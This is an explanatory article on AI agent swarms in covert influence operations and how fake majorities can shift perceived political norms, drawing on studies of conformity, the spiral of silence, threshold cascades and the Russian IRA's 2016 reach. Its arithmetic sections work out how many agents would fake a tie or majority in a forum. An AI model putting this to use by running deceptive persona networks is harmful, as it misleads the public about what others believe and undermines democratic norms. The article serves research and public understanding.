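# Coordinated AI agents and the shifting of political norms

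## What influence networks are and what a political norm is

An influence network is a group of social media accounts that one operator controls or steers to change what a public believes or does, while hiding the operator's identity or aims. Governments, political consultancies and commercial contractors have all run them. The accounts may spread false claims. They may also make a position look more common or more acceptable than it is. If a single office uses three hundred accounts with different names and home towns to write that the last election was stolen, a reader may conclude that many people think so and that it is now acceptable to say so publicly.

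For a long time this took either a large staff or crude software. The bots in earlier campaigns were often "repetitive, brittle, and poor at conversation", as Olejnik and Schroeder write in *IO Factory* (2026), and more plausible posts needed human writers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of that work.

### Bots, sockpuppets and influence operations

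A bot is an account that software runs, wholly or in part. Some bots are labeled as bots, such as an account that posts earthquake readings. Others pass for ordinary users. In a 2022 Carnegie Endowment handbook, Ben Nimmo, who has investigated influence operations since 2014, describes a group of such Twitter accounts, most likely automated, that all had cartoon cats as profile pictures and retweeted one another's posts of a pro-Chinese video.

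A sockpuppet is an account with an invented identity, whether a person or a program writes its posts. In late 2025, some accounts on X began to complain that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. According to OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), the claims were false and the people making them probably did not exist.

Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means passing off an organised campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. A developer might astroturf by paying an agency to run forty accounts posing as local residents who support a new car park. Real grievances make good cover for such campaigns. OpenAI reported that operators of Chinese origin exploited existing American worries about energy prices and data centres.

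"Influence operation" is the broadest of these terms. It means an organised effort to change a public's views or behaviour while hiding who is behind it or what they intend. Such an operation does not have to involve a fake crowd. For example, the Russian operation Secondary Infektion mostly posted forged documents and accompanying articles on more than 300 platforms and forums.

Coordinated inauthentic behavior is a term from platform rulebooks for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing. Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, described the target of Facebook's policy as "coordinated campaigns that seek to manipulate public debate" and counted more than 50 networks that the company had removed in a year. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, requires that false identities be central to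 the operation and that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. The definition no longer includes an aim of manipulating public debate. The policy also no longer lists deception about the popularity of content, which is the deception that matters most for creating a false majority. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Uganda's 2021 general election, in which Facebook suspended a set of government-related accounts for coordinated inauthentic behavior and the authorities then blocked Facebook.

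Automation, deception and coordination appear throughout these definitions. Each can occur without the others, though people often treat them as one thing. The earthquake bot is automated but neither deceptive nor coordinated. A person writing alone under an invented name deceives without automation or coordination. Union members who agree to post the same slogan on the same morning are coordinating openly. In practice, open coordination is hard to tell from covert coordination because real grassroots activity also comes in bursts, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) concede in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They add that AI tools might help people who lack the time or language skills take part in politics, if users disclose the tools and impersonate nobody.

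Automation is a poor test of whether an operation is objectionable. Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* proposes three other criteria: how transparent the origin is, how good the content is, and what the audience is urged to do. One difficult case is what researchers call cyborg propaganda, in which real supporters post centrally produced, AI-written messages from their own accounts. A rule centred on false identities would seem to miss this, because the supporters use their real names and only appear to be speaking independently.

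### Norms, attitudes, beliefs and votes

A political norm is a shared expectation about what people do, or ought to do, in political life. Many are unwritten, such as the expectation that a losing candidate will concede and their supporters will accept the result.

A political norm consists in what citizens expect of one another, which is distinct from their factual beliefs, attitudes and votes. A voter whose candidate has just lost narrowly may hold the factual belief that officials counted the ballots correctly. Such beliefs are fairly common. *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) reports that after the November 2026 midterms, nearly all voters who had backed Democrats, and 81% of those who had backed Republicans, were confident that their own vote had been counted accurately. The voter may also have the attitude that losers should accept results.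 A person can hold that attitude without the belief, since someone who suspects errors in the count may still accept the outcome for the sake of peace. Her vote reflects many considerations, so a candidate's tax plan might win her support even though the candidate once refused to concede.

Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) state in *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* that a democratic norm is made of mutual expectations, so adding up everyone's private support for democratic rules does not measure its strength. A person's perceived norm is what they believe about others, and it can be wrong.

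After the 2020 presidential election, Americans on average underestimated each other's support for democratic norms. Weinschenk, Panagopoulos and van der Linden (2021), in *Democratic Norms, Social Projection, and False Consensus*, surveyed 1,750 Americans in December 2020, a few weeks after the vote. 74% of respondents said that they accepted the result. On average, respondents guessed that 63% of Americans would accept it, and 22% of respondents guessed less than half. The gap was wider for the peaceful transfer of power, which 89% supported, while the average guess was 67%.

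The error is larger across party lines. In two studies, Pasek and colleagues asked 2,200 Democrats and Republicans how much they valued things like fraud-free elections on a scale from 0 to 100. Both parties averaged around 90. Yet Democrats thought the average Democrat would score 32 to 39 points above the average Republican, and Republicans thought the average Republican would score 40 to 41 points above the average Democrat. Respondents who perceived a larger gap were also more willing to bend democratic rules in their own party's favour. This correlation was clear among Republicans and weak or absent among Democrats, and it does not show which came first. The proposed explanation is deterrence. Each party keeps to the rules partly because it expects the other to, so a party that expects its opponents to cheat has a reason to cheat first.

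Psychologists divide perceived norms into descriptive ones, about what others do, and injunctive ones, about what others approve of. For example, "losing candidates concede" is descriptive, and "people think losing candidates should concede" is injunctive. Two American polls from October 2026 illustrate the difference, though neither measures a perceived norm directly. In a poll reported in ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident* (2026), most respondents were not confident that President Trump would accept the midterm results if Republicans lost, which is an expectation about conduct, though only one man's. *NEW POLL* (Raderstorf and Kaplan, 2026), a survey of 806 voters for a pro-democracy newsletter, found strong disapproval of election denial, including among Republicans. If enough people come to expect behavior they condemn, the descriptive norm has weakened even though everyone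 disapproves as much as before.

A perceived norm can change while private attitudes stay the same because the two respond to different information. People's attitudes change when they reconsider the issue itself, while their perception of a norm changes when they learn something, true or false, about other people. The US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage was a signal about other people's views. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* reports that perceived public support for same-sex marriage rose among 1,063 people surveyed in five waves around the ruling. Their own attitudes did not change, according to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017). In a separate controlled experiment, however, news that a favourable ruling was likely shifted both perceived norms and personal attitudes.

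An operator may therefore be able to weaken a norm without changing people's own views. For example, it may be enough to make people who accept an election result think that few others do, without convincing anyone that the election was stolen.

### AI agents and three levels of use

A language model by itself takes in some text, produces more text, and then stops. An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, with memory and the ability to act. Software runs the model in a loop. In one turn of the loop on a social platform, the agent might read the replies to its last post, look up what it has already told the person it is answering, pick a response, post it, and store the outcome for the next turn.

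Some uses of AI in influence operations don't involve agents. The October 2026 paper by Schroeder and colleagues is about Mali and Ethiopia, but it offers general definitions that separate three levels of use. For example, an operator might want a losing party's supporters to think that hardly anyone on their side accepts the vote count.

At the level of AI-assisted content production, a chatbot replaces a copywriter. A staff member asks it for fifty versions of the same angry comment, perhaps in three languages, and people do the rest.

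With centrally managed synthetic personas, the operator now has fifty accounts, each with its own name, job and way of writing, and software keeps these identities distinct. An account posing as a retired nurse and another posing as a young mechanic express the day's message in different words. A human still chooses that message and largely directs which account says what.

In an autonomous swarm, the agents take over much of that direction. They detect that the nurse's posts do well among veterans, shift effort there, drop an argument that readers keep rebutting, and divide the work among themselves. The paper splits this top level into two types. In adaptive multi-agent campaigns, agents change messages and targets in response to engagement, with less human supervision. In goal-revising swarms, which the paper treats as speculative, they also change the campaign's intermediate objectives.

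On this account, a swarm consists of several agents that act toward a shared objective, keep identities or roles over time, adapt to what happens, and can reallocate tasks as a group. All five properties are matters of degree. Volume is not one of them, so a flood of AI-written posts is not in itself a swarm, and neither is a set of accounts that repost central messages on a fixed timetable. The threshold for autonomy is less settled. The January 2026 article in *Science* by Schroeder and colleagues requires "minimal human oversight", whereas the October definition requires only "some degree of operational autonomy". An operation that a person checks every morning could therefore meet the October definition but not the one in *Science*.

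The October paper finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It forecasts that mixed operations will come first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge and credible accounts while models supply volume, translation and variation.

### From a post to a changed norm

A fabricated post can change political life in four steps. First, the operator creates accounts and posts (production). Second, real people outside the operation see the posts (reach). Third, those people revise their estimate of what others do or approve of (the perceived norm). Fourth, people act on the revised estimate (behaviour). For example, a voter might stop defending the vote count in front of friends, or a candidate might decide that refusing to concede will now do them little harm.

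Each step needs its own evidence. Post counts measure production, and view counts measure reach. To measure perceived norms, researchers have to ask people what they believe about other people, as Weinschenk and colleagues did. Ten thousand posts read only by other fake accounts have no reach. Even posts that reach real readers may not change perceived norms, because readers must also take the voices to be independent. If they do, the operator has achieved synthetic consensus, an appearance of wide agreement among accounts under common control. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* calls this the illusion that "everyone is saying this". An operation can also change behaviour by persuading people directly, without changing perceived norms, so a change in behaviour does not prove that a norm has changed.

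Investigators often measure reach with the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo introduced in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. It is based on how many communities the material reaches and how many platforms it appears on. A community is a self-defined group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Platforms include newspapers, broadcasters and the public statements of celebrities. Most of the examples below come from Nimmo's later chapter for the Carnegie Endowment.

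- Category One: one platform, one community. Bots that retweet each other while everyone else ignores them belong here. So does a partisan page with thousands of followers, if they all agree already and nobody carries its posts elsewhere.
- Category Two: several platforms but a single community, or several communities on a single platform. Secondary Infektion usually fitted the first description. A 2019 Instagram operation by Russia's Internet Research Agency fitted the second, with memes that got to Black Lives Matter supporters, gun-rights supporters and conservatives but never left Instagram.
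- Category Three: several platforms and several communities. The pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage, owner of the cartoon cats, got this far in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its content. Journalists may soon notice an operation of this size.
- Category Four: mainstream media carry the material uncritically, whether or not they endorse it. In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts in an article about Starbucks and refugees.
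- Category Five: a celebrity or politician amplifies it. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presented leaked trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online. This ranks above press coverage because a politician draws many outlets at once, and a pop star brings in people who never read the news.
- Category Six: the operation triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or, in the 2020 wording, includes a call for violence. The 2022 version asks instead for an actual effect or a credible risk of one, so a vague threat with no means behind it no longer qualifies. Nimmo places the storming of the US Congress on 6 January 2021 here, after a long campaign of false claims about electoral fraud.

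A long-running operation's rating can rise and fall. One Spamouflage video did not catch on and was rated a Two, but another reached a Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers.

The scale measures potential impact, and Nimmo cautions, "Being seen by an audience is not enough for success". Even Category Six, which refers to events in the world, does not establish how much of an event the operation caused. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality but fits badly where wide exposure is unnecessary. It starts from a case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in April 2025, in which a firm-for-hire used fake personas to promote its clients' political narratives. Anthropic called for measures of relationship building and community integration alongside the scale. The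 lack of such measures matters particularly for norms. A group of agents that spent a year in one town's online forum and convinced its members that none of their neighbours accepted the election result would still rate a Category One.

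## How an apparent majority changes what people treat as normal

Nobody can observe public opinion directly. A woman who wonders whether her neighbours accept an election result sees some posts, hears some conversations, perhaps reads a poll, and estimates from these what most people think. She then adjusts what she says and does. An operator with many accounts changes the sample she starts from by adding voices to it.

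She may hear the extra voices without concluding that the public agrees with them, or she may revise her estimate of public opinion and still act as she did before.

### The arithmetic of a false majority

Suppose that n people post about a question in some online space and that a share p of them are in favour. An operator adds b agents, all in favour. There are now pn + b favourable voices among n + b voices in total, so

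visible share in favour = (pn + b) / (n + b)

Suppose 1,000 people on a forum are arguing about a vote count, and 30% of them want officials to throw it out. If an operator adds 400 AI agents that agree with the 30%, readers see 700 of 1,400 participants taking that position, or half, even though no human has changed their mind.

Most readers scroll without tallying the accounts on each side, so the operator can use fewer agents and have each one post more often. If each of the 1,000 humans posts once and 100 agents post four times each, 700 of the 1,400 posts call for throwing out the count. That is again half the posts, although only 400 of the 1,100 accounts (36%) take that side.

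Rearranging the formula gives the number of agents needed for a visible share s: b = n(s − p)/(1 − s). In the same forum, 60% takes 750 agents and 90% takes 6,000. A tie takes only 400, so it requires far fewer agents than apparent unanimity. The number needed for a tie is the human opponents minus the human supporters, here 700 − 300, so each opponent who stops posting reduces it by one. With 200 agents the visible share is 42%, but if 200 of the 700 opponents then stop posting, it rises to 50%, or 500 out of 1,000.

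The n in the formula is the number of people who post, usually a small part of the audience. *Science by social media* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that 0.06% of the users of NPR, the American public radio network, commented on its site. At that rate, a site with a million readers would have 600 commenters. If 30% of them were in favour and the rest against, 240 agents posting in favour could make the two sides look equal to all the readers.

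All this describes what is on the screen, assuming that the reader sees a representative sample of the posts and believes each account belongs to a different person. What the reader then concludes about the public is an empirical question.

### What readers infer

Lewandowsky and colleagues tested the inference with 393 Americans. Each participant read a blog post that either endorsed or rejected mainstream climate science, followed by ten comments under ten invented names, all taking the same side. Participants then estimated how many out of 100 readers supported the post's argument. After the pro-science post, the average estimate was 65 when the comments were supportive and 48 when they were hostile. The contrarian post produced almost the same two averages.

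Ten strangers moved the estimate by about 16 points, which is a lot for one short thread, but the visible share of supportive comments had gone from 0% to 100%. People who saw no supportive comments still guessed that about half the readers agreed with the post, so they must have been drawing on something besides the thread. If estimates moved in proportion to the visible share, raising that share from 30% to 50% would add only about three points to perceived support, but the relationship may not be proportional. Lewandowsky and colleagues leave open whether one dissenting comment would break the impression of consensus, or whether 70% agreement would be enough to create it.

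Participants' own views of climate change hardly changed. After the pro-science post, average acceptance of climate science on a five-point scale was 3.41 with supportive comments and 3.40 with hostile ones. The comments had a direct effect only among the 183 people who spent a plausible amount of time reading them. For the full sample, a statistical model suggested a small indirect effect, in which hostile comments lowered the perceived consensus and thereby lowered acceptance by 0.13 points.

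Researchers in that experiment asked about readers of one blog post, a narrower group than the public. In *Can online exemplars trigger a spiral of silence?*, Zerback and Fawzi (2017) asked 364 participants in Germany about the whole population. Participants watched a short video of a young immigrant bullying a German child. Most then saw a Facebook discussion with either two or ten comments about whether the state should evict violent immigrants. Even these few comments considerably changed participants' estimates of public support for eviction.

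Warning readers about forged comments gives them limited protection. In a 2021 experiment by Thomas Zerback and Florian Töpfl, summarised in the University of Passau's *New article published*, a few forged comments were enough to bias readers' perceptions of public opinion. The researchers tried three kinds of forewarning, but only one worked, and its effect was short-lived.

Comments are one source of perceived norms among several. People also learn what others think from summaries, such as a poll, and from institutions, according to earlier work by the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*. Their study of the 2015 same-sex marriage ruling, after which perceived support rose but personal attitudes did not, is the best evidence from outside the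 laboratory that perceived norms can move alone. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* reports the same pattern in a second data set, which compared different people instead of following the same ones. Perceptions rose among liberals and conservatives alike, as Behavioral Scientist notes in *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*

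Tankard argues that attitudes stayed stable because people's opinions are connected to their other views, such as religious ones. The surveys cannot separate the effect of the ruling itself from that of the news coverage and celebrations that came with it. A supreme court is also far more authoritative than a few hundred strangers online, so the study does not show that fake accounts could have the same effect.

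Telling people how many experts agree on a scientific question also changes their perception of that agreement more than their own attitudes. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* (Lewandowsky and van der Linden, 2022) cites meta-analyses of experiments with such messages. The messages raised perceived agreement by about half a standard deviation (0.56), but moved people's own attitudes by only about a tenth of a standard deviation (0.09 and 0.12 in two estimates).

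### Conformity, pluralistic ignorance and silence

When people believe that a majority holds a view, they may go along with it or stop talking about the subject. Psychologists have separate names for these responses and for the mistaken belief that can cause them.

Conformity means changing what one says or does to match a majority. In Solomon Asch's classic demonstration from the 1950s, people judged the length of a line after hearing several confederates of the experimenter give the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in Bern with 202 usable participants, each placed among five confederates (*The power of social influence*, 2023). When the confederates answered wrongly, 33% of participants' answers were also wrong, whereas almost nobody erred when the confederates were right.

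The same participants then answered five political questions aloud. Asked whether Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% agreed if the confederates had said yes and 29% if they had said no. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. This gap is between people who faced opposite majorities, so either majority alone would have moved people less. Because everyone answered in public, the results don't show who changed their minds and who just didn't want to stand out.

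Going along with a majority is often sensible because, as Lewandowsky and colleagues point out, many independent people are a better guide than a few when someone is unsure. This reasoning fails when the members of the majority are not independent. For example, four hundred agents run by one operator provide no more information than the operator alone.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group hold a view but wrongly think that most others don't. It need not involve any change in behaviour. Lewandowsky and van der Linden give an Australian example. More than half of the respondents in one study correctly identified human causes of climate change, yet they thought only 40% of people shared their opinion. The 5% or so who denied that the climate was changing thought that more than 40% agreed with them. This second error is the false-consensus effect, in which people overestimate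 how many others share their view. Both errors can arise without an operator, but either could make an operator's task easier.

The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the theory of the spiral of silence, in which people who believe they are in the minority on a morally charged issue keep quiet because they fear social isolation. Their silence makes the other side look larger, which silences more people. Eventually one opinion dominates in public, which may not be the one most people hold.

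Solid evidence shows that individuals are more willing to speak when they believe others agree, but this link in the spiral is weak. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018), a meta-analysis of 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants, found a correlation of 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the differences in people's willingness to speak. The correlation was no weaker online than offline, and it was largest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected their own lives.

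These responses can reinforce one another. In a hypothetical local party branch, 60 of 100 members privately accept a vote count. After a month of planted posts in the branch's online group, most of the 60 think hardly anyone else accepts it, which is pluralistic ignorance. Some of them stop defending the count, which starts a spiral of silence. When the chair asks each member in turn, a few of the 60 say they have doubts too, which is conformity. The next member to arrive then hears doubts from real people, and deleting the fake accounts would not undo that.

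### Thresholds and cascades

How far such a process goes depends on how people's reactions combine. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this for situations in which each person chooses between two actions and the appeal of each depends on how many others choose it. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of acting, as the person sees them, start to outweigh the drawbacks. In a riot, for instance, the risk of arrest falls as more people join, so a cautious person waits for a larger crowd.

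Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. Each will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but no one joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds are nearly identical, yet the first produces a hundred rioters and the second only one. Granovetter concludes that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does.

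Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at or below x, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. Everyone whose threshold has been met joins in the next period, so r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. The process stops when F(r) = r, meaning that the people who have joined are exactly those whose thresholds have been met.

Fake participants increase the number of people who appear to be taking part without changing anyone's threshold. If one fake rioter joins the crowd that stalled, the people in the square see two rioters, so the two people with threshold 2 join in, and the cascade then runs to all 100. The fake could leave once those two have joined, since three real rioters are enough to bring in the person with threshold 3. Something similar might happen among a hundred party officials who would each reject an election result if enough colleagues did so first.

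Operators can't set off cascades at will, because they don't know anyone's threshold. Since the outcome is so sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds, adding one fake voice usually makes no difference. In a crowd where the next-lowest threshold was 30, one extra rioter would draw in no one else. Granovetter also stresses that the model takes people's preferences as given. It does not explain where the thresholds come from.

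### Critical mass in a naming game

Granovetter's crowd is a thought experiment. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) ran a real experiment in which they could vary the size of a determined minority. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed both the same picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name.

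The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name. In each of five pairs of groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of one group and 25% to 31% of the other. In the groups with the smaller minorities, an average of 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In all five groups with the larger minorities, most participants switched. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

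In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the data, a quarter of a group can change the name that the other three quarters use. Each person remembers roughly the last dozen encounters and picks the name most likely to match the next partner's. By chance, a few people meet the new name in most of their recent encounters and switch, which makes others more likely to meet it and switch too. These converts accumulate only if the minority promoting the new name exceeds a critical size; otherwise they switch back to the old one. The model predicts that this tipping point is 24.3% in large populations. It is higher when people have longer memories, but stays well below half.

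Centola and colleagues say explicitly that they do not expect the 25% figure to be universal, though some people now cite it as a law of social change. The figure also measures a share of each person's interactions rather than a share of what they can see. Players in the game never saw a crowd, and they switched because keeping the old name had begun to lose them money in their own exchanges. Adding about 333 agents to a population of 1,000 humans would make agents a quarter of the total, but those agents would also have to account for about a quarter of each person's dealings on the matter. Agents that made up a quarter of the accounts on one website would not reach that share for someone who mostly discusses politics at work.

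The researchers had covert accounts in mind as an application. They mention the 50 Cent Party, people the Chinese government reportedly paid to steer online discussion towards national pride and away from grievances. Researchers have since run naming games with AI agents in place of people.

### A small share of bots in a simulated network

In *Are social bots a real threat?*, Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) reported a much lower figure than 25%. They simulated the spiral of silence on a social network and found that, in a highly polarised setting, bots making up 2% to 4% of the network could be enough to tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases. The result depended on where the bots sat in the network and how densely connected it was.

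The rules of the simulation matter a great deal here. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, reused the same simulated people and set out how they behave. Each has one of two opinions, assigned with equal probability, and never changes it. Each also has a fixed willingness to self-censor and a level of confidence that goes up and down. At every step, a simulated person looks at those neighbours in the network who are currently speaking and computes

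opinion climate = (supporters − opponents) / (supporters + opponents)

A positive climate raises a person's confidence and a negative one lowers it. The person speaks only while their confidence exceeds their willingness to self-censor. For example, someone with two speaking neighbours who agree and four who disagree faces a climate of (2 − 4)/6, or about −0.33. Adding two bots that disagree would make it (2 − 6)/8, or −0.5. Neighbours who have gone quiet aren't counted, so one person's silence can lower the climate for others who share their view and lead them to stop speaking too.

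The finding is about who keeps talking, and nobody in the simulation is ever persuaded of anything. The simulation also starts from an even split, where a small push matters most. In the visible-share formula, adding 40 agents to 1,000 people who are split 50–50 raises the share of the agents' side from 50% to just under 52%. Because the two sides start out equal, each would finish ahead in about half of the runs without any agents, so "two out of three" should be compared with one half rather than zero.

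The result also depends on other conditions. When Cabrera and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, the initial split of opinion affected the outcome most, and a minority of less than about 30% fell almost entirely silent even without bots. They also divided 1,000 simulated people into communities with few links between them. A minority opinion survived better when there were more of these communities, since its holders could find one where they were not outnumbered.

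The simulation also assumes that bots have human neighbours, all of whom give a bot's voice the same weight as a friend's. According to the research that *The strength of weak bots* sets out to explain, real bots tend to have very limited contact with human users. The paper's own simulation suggests that bots might still spread falsehoods successfully, so limited contact alone does not rule out their influence. Still, the 2% to 4% figure comes from one model and is not a safety limit for a platform.

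### From laboratory conventions to politics

Players in the naming game had no reason to prefer one name to another, except that they earned more by using the name others used. Political norms are very different. A candidate who refuses to concede may gain office or lose a career, and a voter who speaks up may lose friends.

Higher stakes can either reduce conformity or increase it. When Franzen and Mader paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the error rate in the line task fell from 33% to 25%. They also describe an earlier eyewitness identification experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, in which a reward roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. Whether officials counted several million ballots properly is a hard question for an ordinary voter, so caring about the answer might make her rely more on other people. When acting on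 that answer carries greater personal risk, however, her threshold for acting is higher, in Granovetter's terms, and fake companions offer no real protection. If an official rejects a result because four hundred fake accounts were cheering, none of those accounts can vote in the next party meeting or help pay a lawyer.

People also feel a loyalty to parties and constitutions that they don't feel to a made-up name for a face. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional attachment to established behaviour can create resistance. When they added a bias towards the old convention to their model, the minority needed to overturn it was only slightly larger. That is reassuring for the theory, but a bias in a decision rule captures little of that loyalty. The political questions asked in Bern don't settle the matter either, because they were moderate and general. Franzen and Mader say it remains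 open whether people would give way on matters closer to their identity.

Identity also affects whose opinions people follow. A Bosnian replication of the Asch experiment, listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, found more conformity when the majority belonged to the participant's own group. This helps an operator, whose agents can claim any identity. But a norm that seems to come from the other side may provoke resistance. A study reported by Inverse found that anti-gay bias had been falling in the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage themselves, but rose there after the same-sex marriage ruling. A norm can therefore spread in one group while hardening opposition in another, and a national average would conceal this.

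In *Bringing Reference Groups Back*, Wang (2014) added reference groups, such as friends and family, to a simulated spiral of silence. A spiral was then no longer guaranteed, and whether a stable one formed depended on the strength of the mass media relative to those groups. The meta-analysis is consistent with this, since it found the largest correlation among family, friends and neighbours. A voter whose whole family accepts an election result has a reason to discount a comment thread attacking it.

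Online comments may also affect what people say offline, however. In the German experiment, people who favoured eviction and then read comments against it became less willing to speak out on the issue, online and offline. If that carries over to ordinary conversation, the voter's family may be quieter than it otherwise would be, and she would have no way of knowing why. The experiment measured willingness just after people read the comments, so it cannot show whether anyone was still holding back a week later.

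People also estimate what the public thinks by projecting from their own opinions and sampling from their social circles, the two processes that Ellerbrock and Neumann examine in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*. This is probably why people who read ten hostile comments still estimate support at close to half. Polls and election results provide a check too, though prominent events can also shift perceived norms in a direction that supporters of democracy would regret. Lewandowsky and van der Linden cite evidence that many people took Donald Trump's victory in 2016 as licence to express xenophobic views that had previously been unacceptable.

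These rival sources are plentiful for a question like whether Americans accept the result of a presidential election, which pollsters ask repeatedly and politicians discuss every day, but scarce for a new issue or a small community that no pollster surveys. Someone who wants to know whether the other members of a county party committee would refuse to certify a result has little evidence besides what those members, or accounts claiming to be them, say.

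## What earlier bot networks and troll farms achieved

Researchers have had many posts from real influence operations to study, but few have determined how those posts affected readers. The best evidence concerns Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), a troll farm closely linked to the Russian government. A troll farm is an organisation that pays people to run sockpuppets, and the IRA's staff posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 presidential election.

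### How common bots were

Varol, Ferrara and colleagues estimated in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. They scored nearly 14 million English-speaking accounts with several models, and the estimate varied with the mix of simple and sophisticated bots each model assumed.

Twitter itself gave a much lower figure, putting false or spam accounts at under 5% of its "monetizable" daily active users in disclosures cited in *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026). *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Elon Musk gave the prevalence of bots as his grounds for trying to back out of buying Twitter.

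Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Varol and colleagues counted automated accounts, including honest ones such as an earthquake bot. A count of false or spam accounts leaves those out but includes sockpuppets run by hand. Definitions can't explain the whole gap, though. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) surveyed the published estimates using Twitter's own definition of spam and still arrived at 9% to 21% of accounts, with an average of about 12.5%. The denominators also differed, since an account that posts through software and never loads an advertisement might not count as a monetizable user. Every outside estimate is also affected by the errors of the classifier used to produce it.

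None of these figures measures political manipulation. The bots that Varol and colleagues found included spammers, self-promoters and accounts that automatically repost material from other apps. People also tend to drop the context when they repeat the numbers. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, gives 9% to 15% as the share of bots among "social media accounts", although the figure came from English-speaking accounts on one platform.

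### How much the bots amplified

Bots post somewhat more than people do. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* uses a labelled sample in which bots averaged 305 tweets each and humans 231. Bots made up 43% of the accounts in that sample, far above any estimate for Twitter as a whole, so the sample is useful here mainly for comparing posting rates. If 12.5% of all accounts were bots and they posted at those rates, they would have written about 16% of the tweets.

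Average figures don't show how active a few accounts were. One study in the 2022 survey found that the most active bots produced a large share of the links to popular news and current events sites. The timing of bot activity may also matter. According to the 2025 review, Twitter bots did most of the early spreading of false information and interacted with influential accounts to widen its reach.

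State-run operations seem to have depended on outsiders for most of their audience. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* (2026) analysed 25 million tweets from 9,071 accounts in seven state campaigns. For the most successful 1% of posts, the operations' own amplification supplied between 0.10% and 5.31% of the reach. The rest apparently came from accounts the operators did not control, though some of those could belong to undetected coordinated networks. Buying a thousand retweeting bots may therefore achieve little unless real users also spread the message.

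### Who received the Russian posts in 2016

In 2016, the IRA published more than 57,000 tweets, about 2,400 Facebook posts and 2,600 Instagram posts. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combines survey answers with Twitter data for the same 1,496 Americans to find out who the tweets reached.

The polling firm YouGov interviewed these people in three waves between April and late October 2016, then asked them after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers collected the posts from every account each person followed during the eight months before the election, 1.2 billion in all, and searched them for posts from accounts that Twitter had since linked to foreign influence campaigns. They counted a post as an exposure if it would have appeared in the person's timeline, including as a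 retweet, though they could not tell whether the person scrolled far enough to see it.

The audience looks huge if one counts everyone who received at least one post. About 63% of respondents had a Russian post in their timelines, which would correspond to roughly 32 million American Twitter users. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures came through retweets by ordinary accounts.

A small group of respondents received most of the posts from Russian accounts. The most exposed 1% accounted for 70% of exposures, and the most exposed 10% accounted for 98%. For posts from the news media, the top 1% accounted for only 24%.

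In a sample of this size, 1% is about fifteen people. The paper's totals imply that these fifteen received around 30,000 Russian posts each, well over a hundred a day. The least exposed 90% received about ten each in eight months. If the IRA created a false majority in anyone's timeline, it did so for very few people.

Most of those people were not undecided voters. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent received about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Russian accounts supplied under 3% of the posts from these three sources. In each week of that month, the median respondent received no Russian posts.

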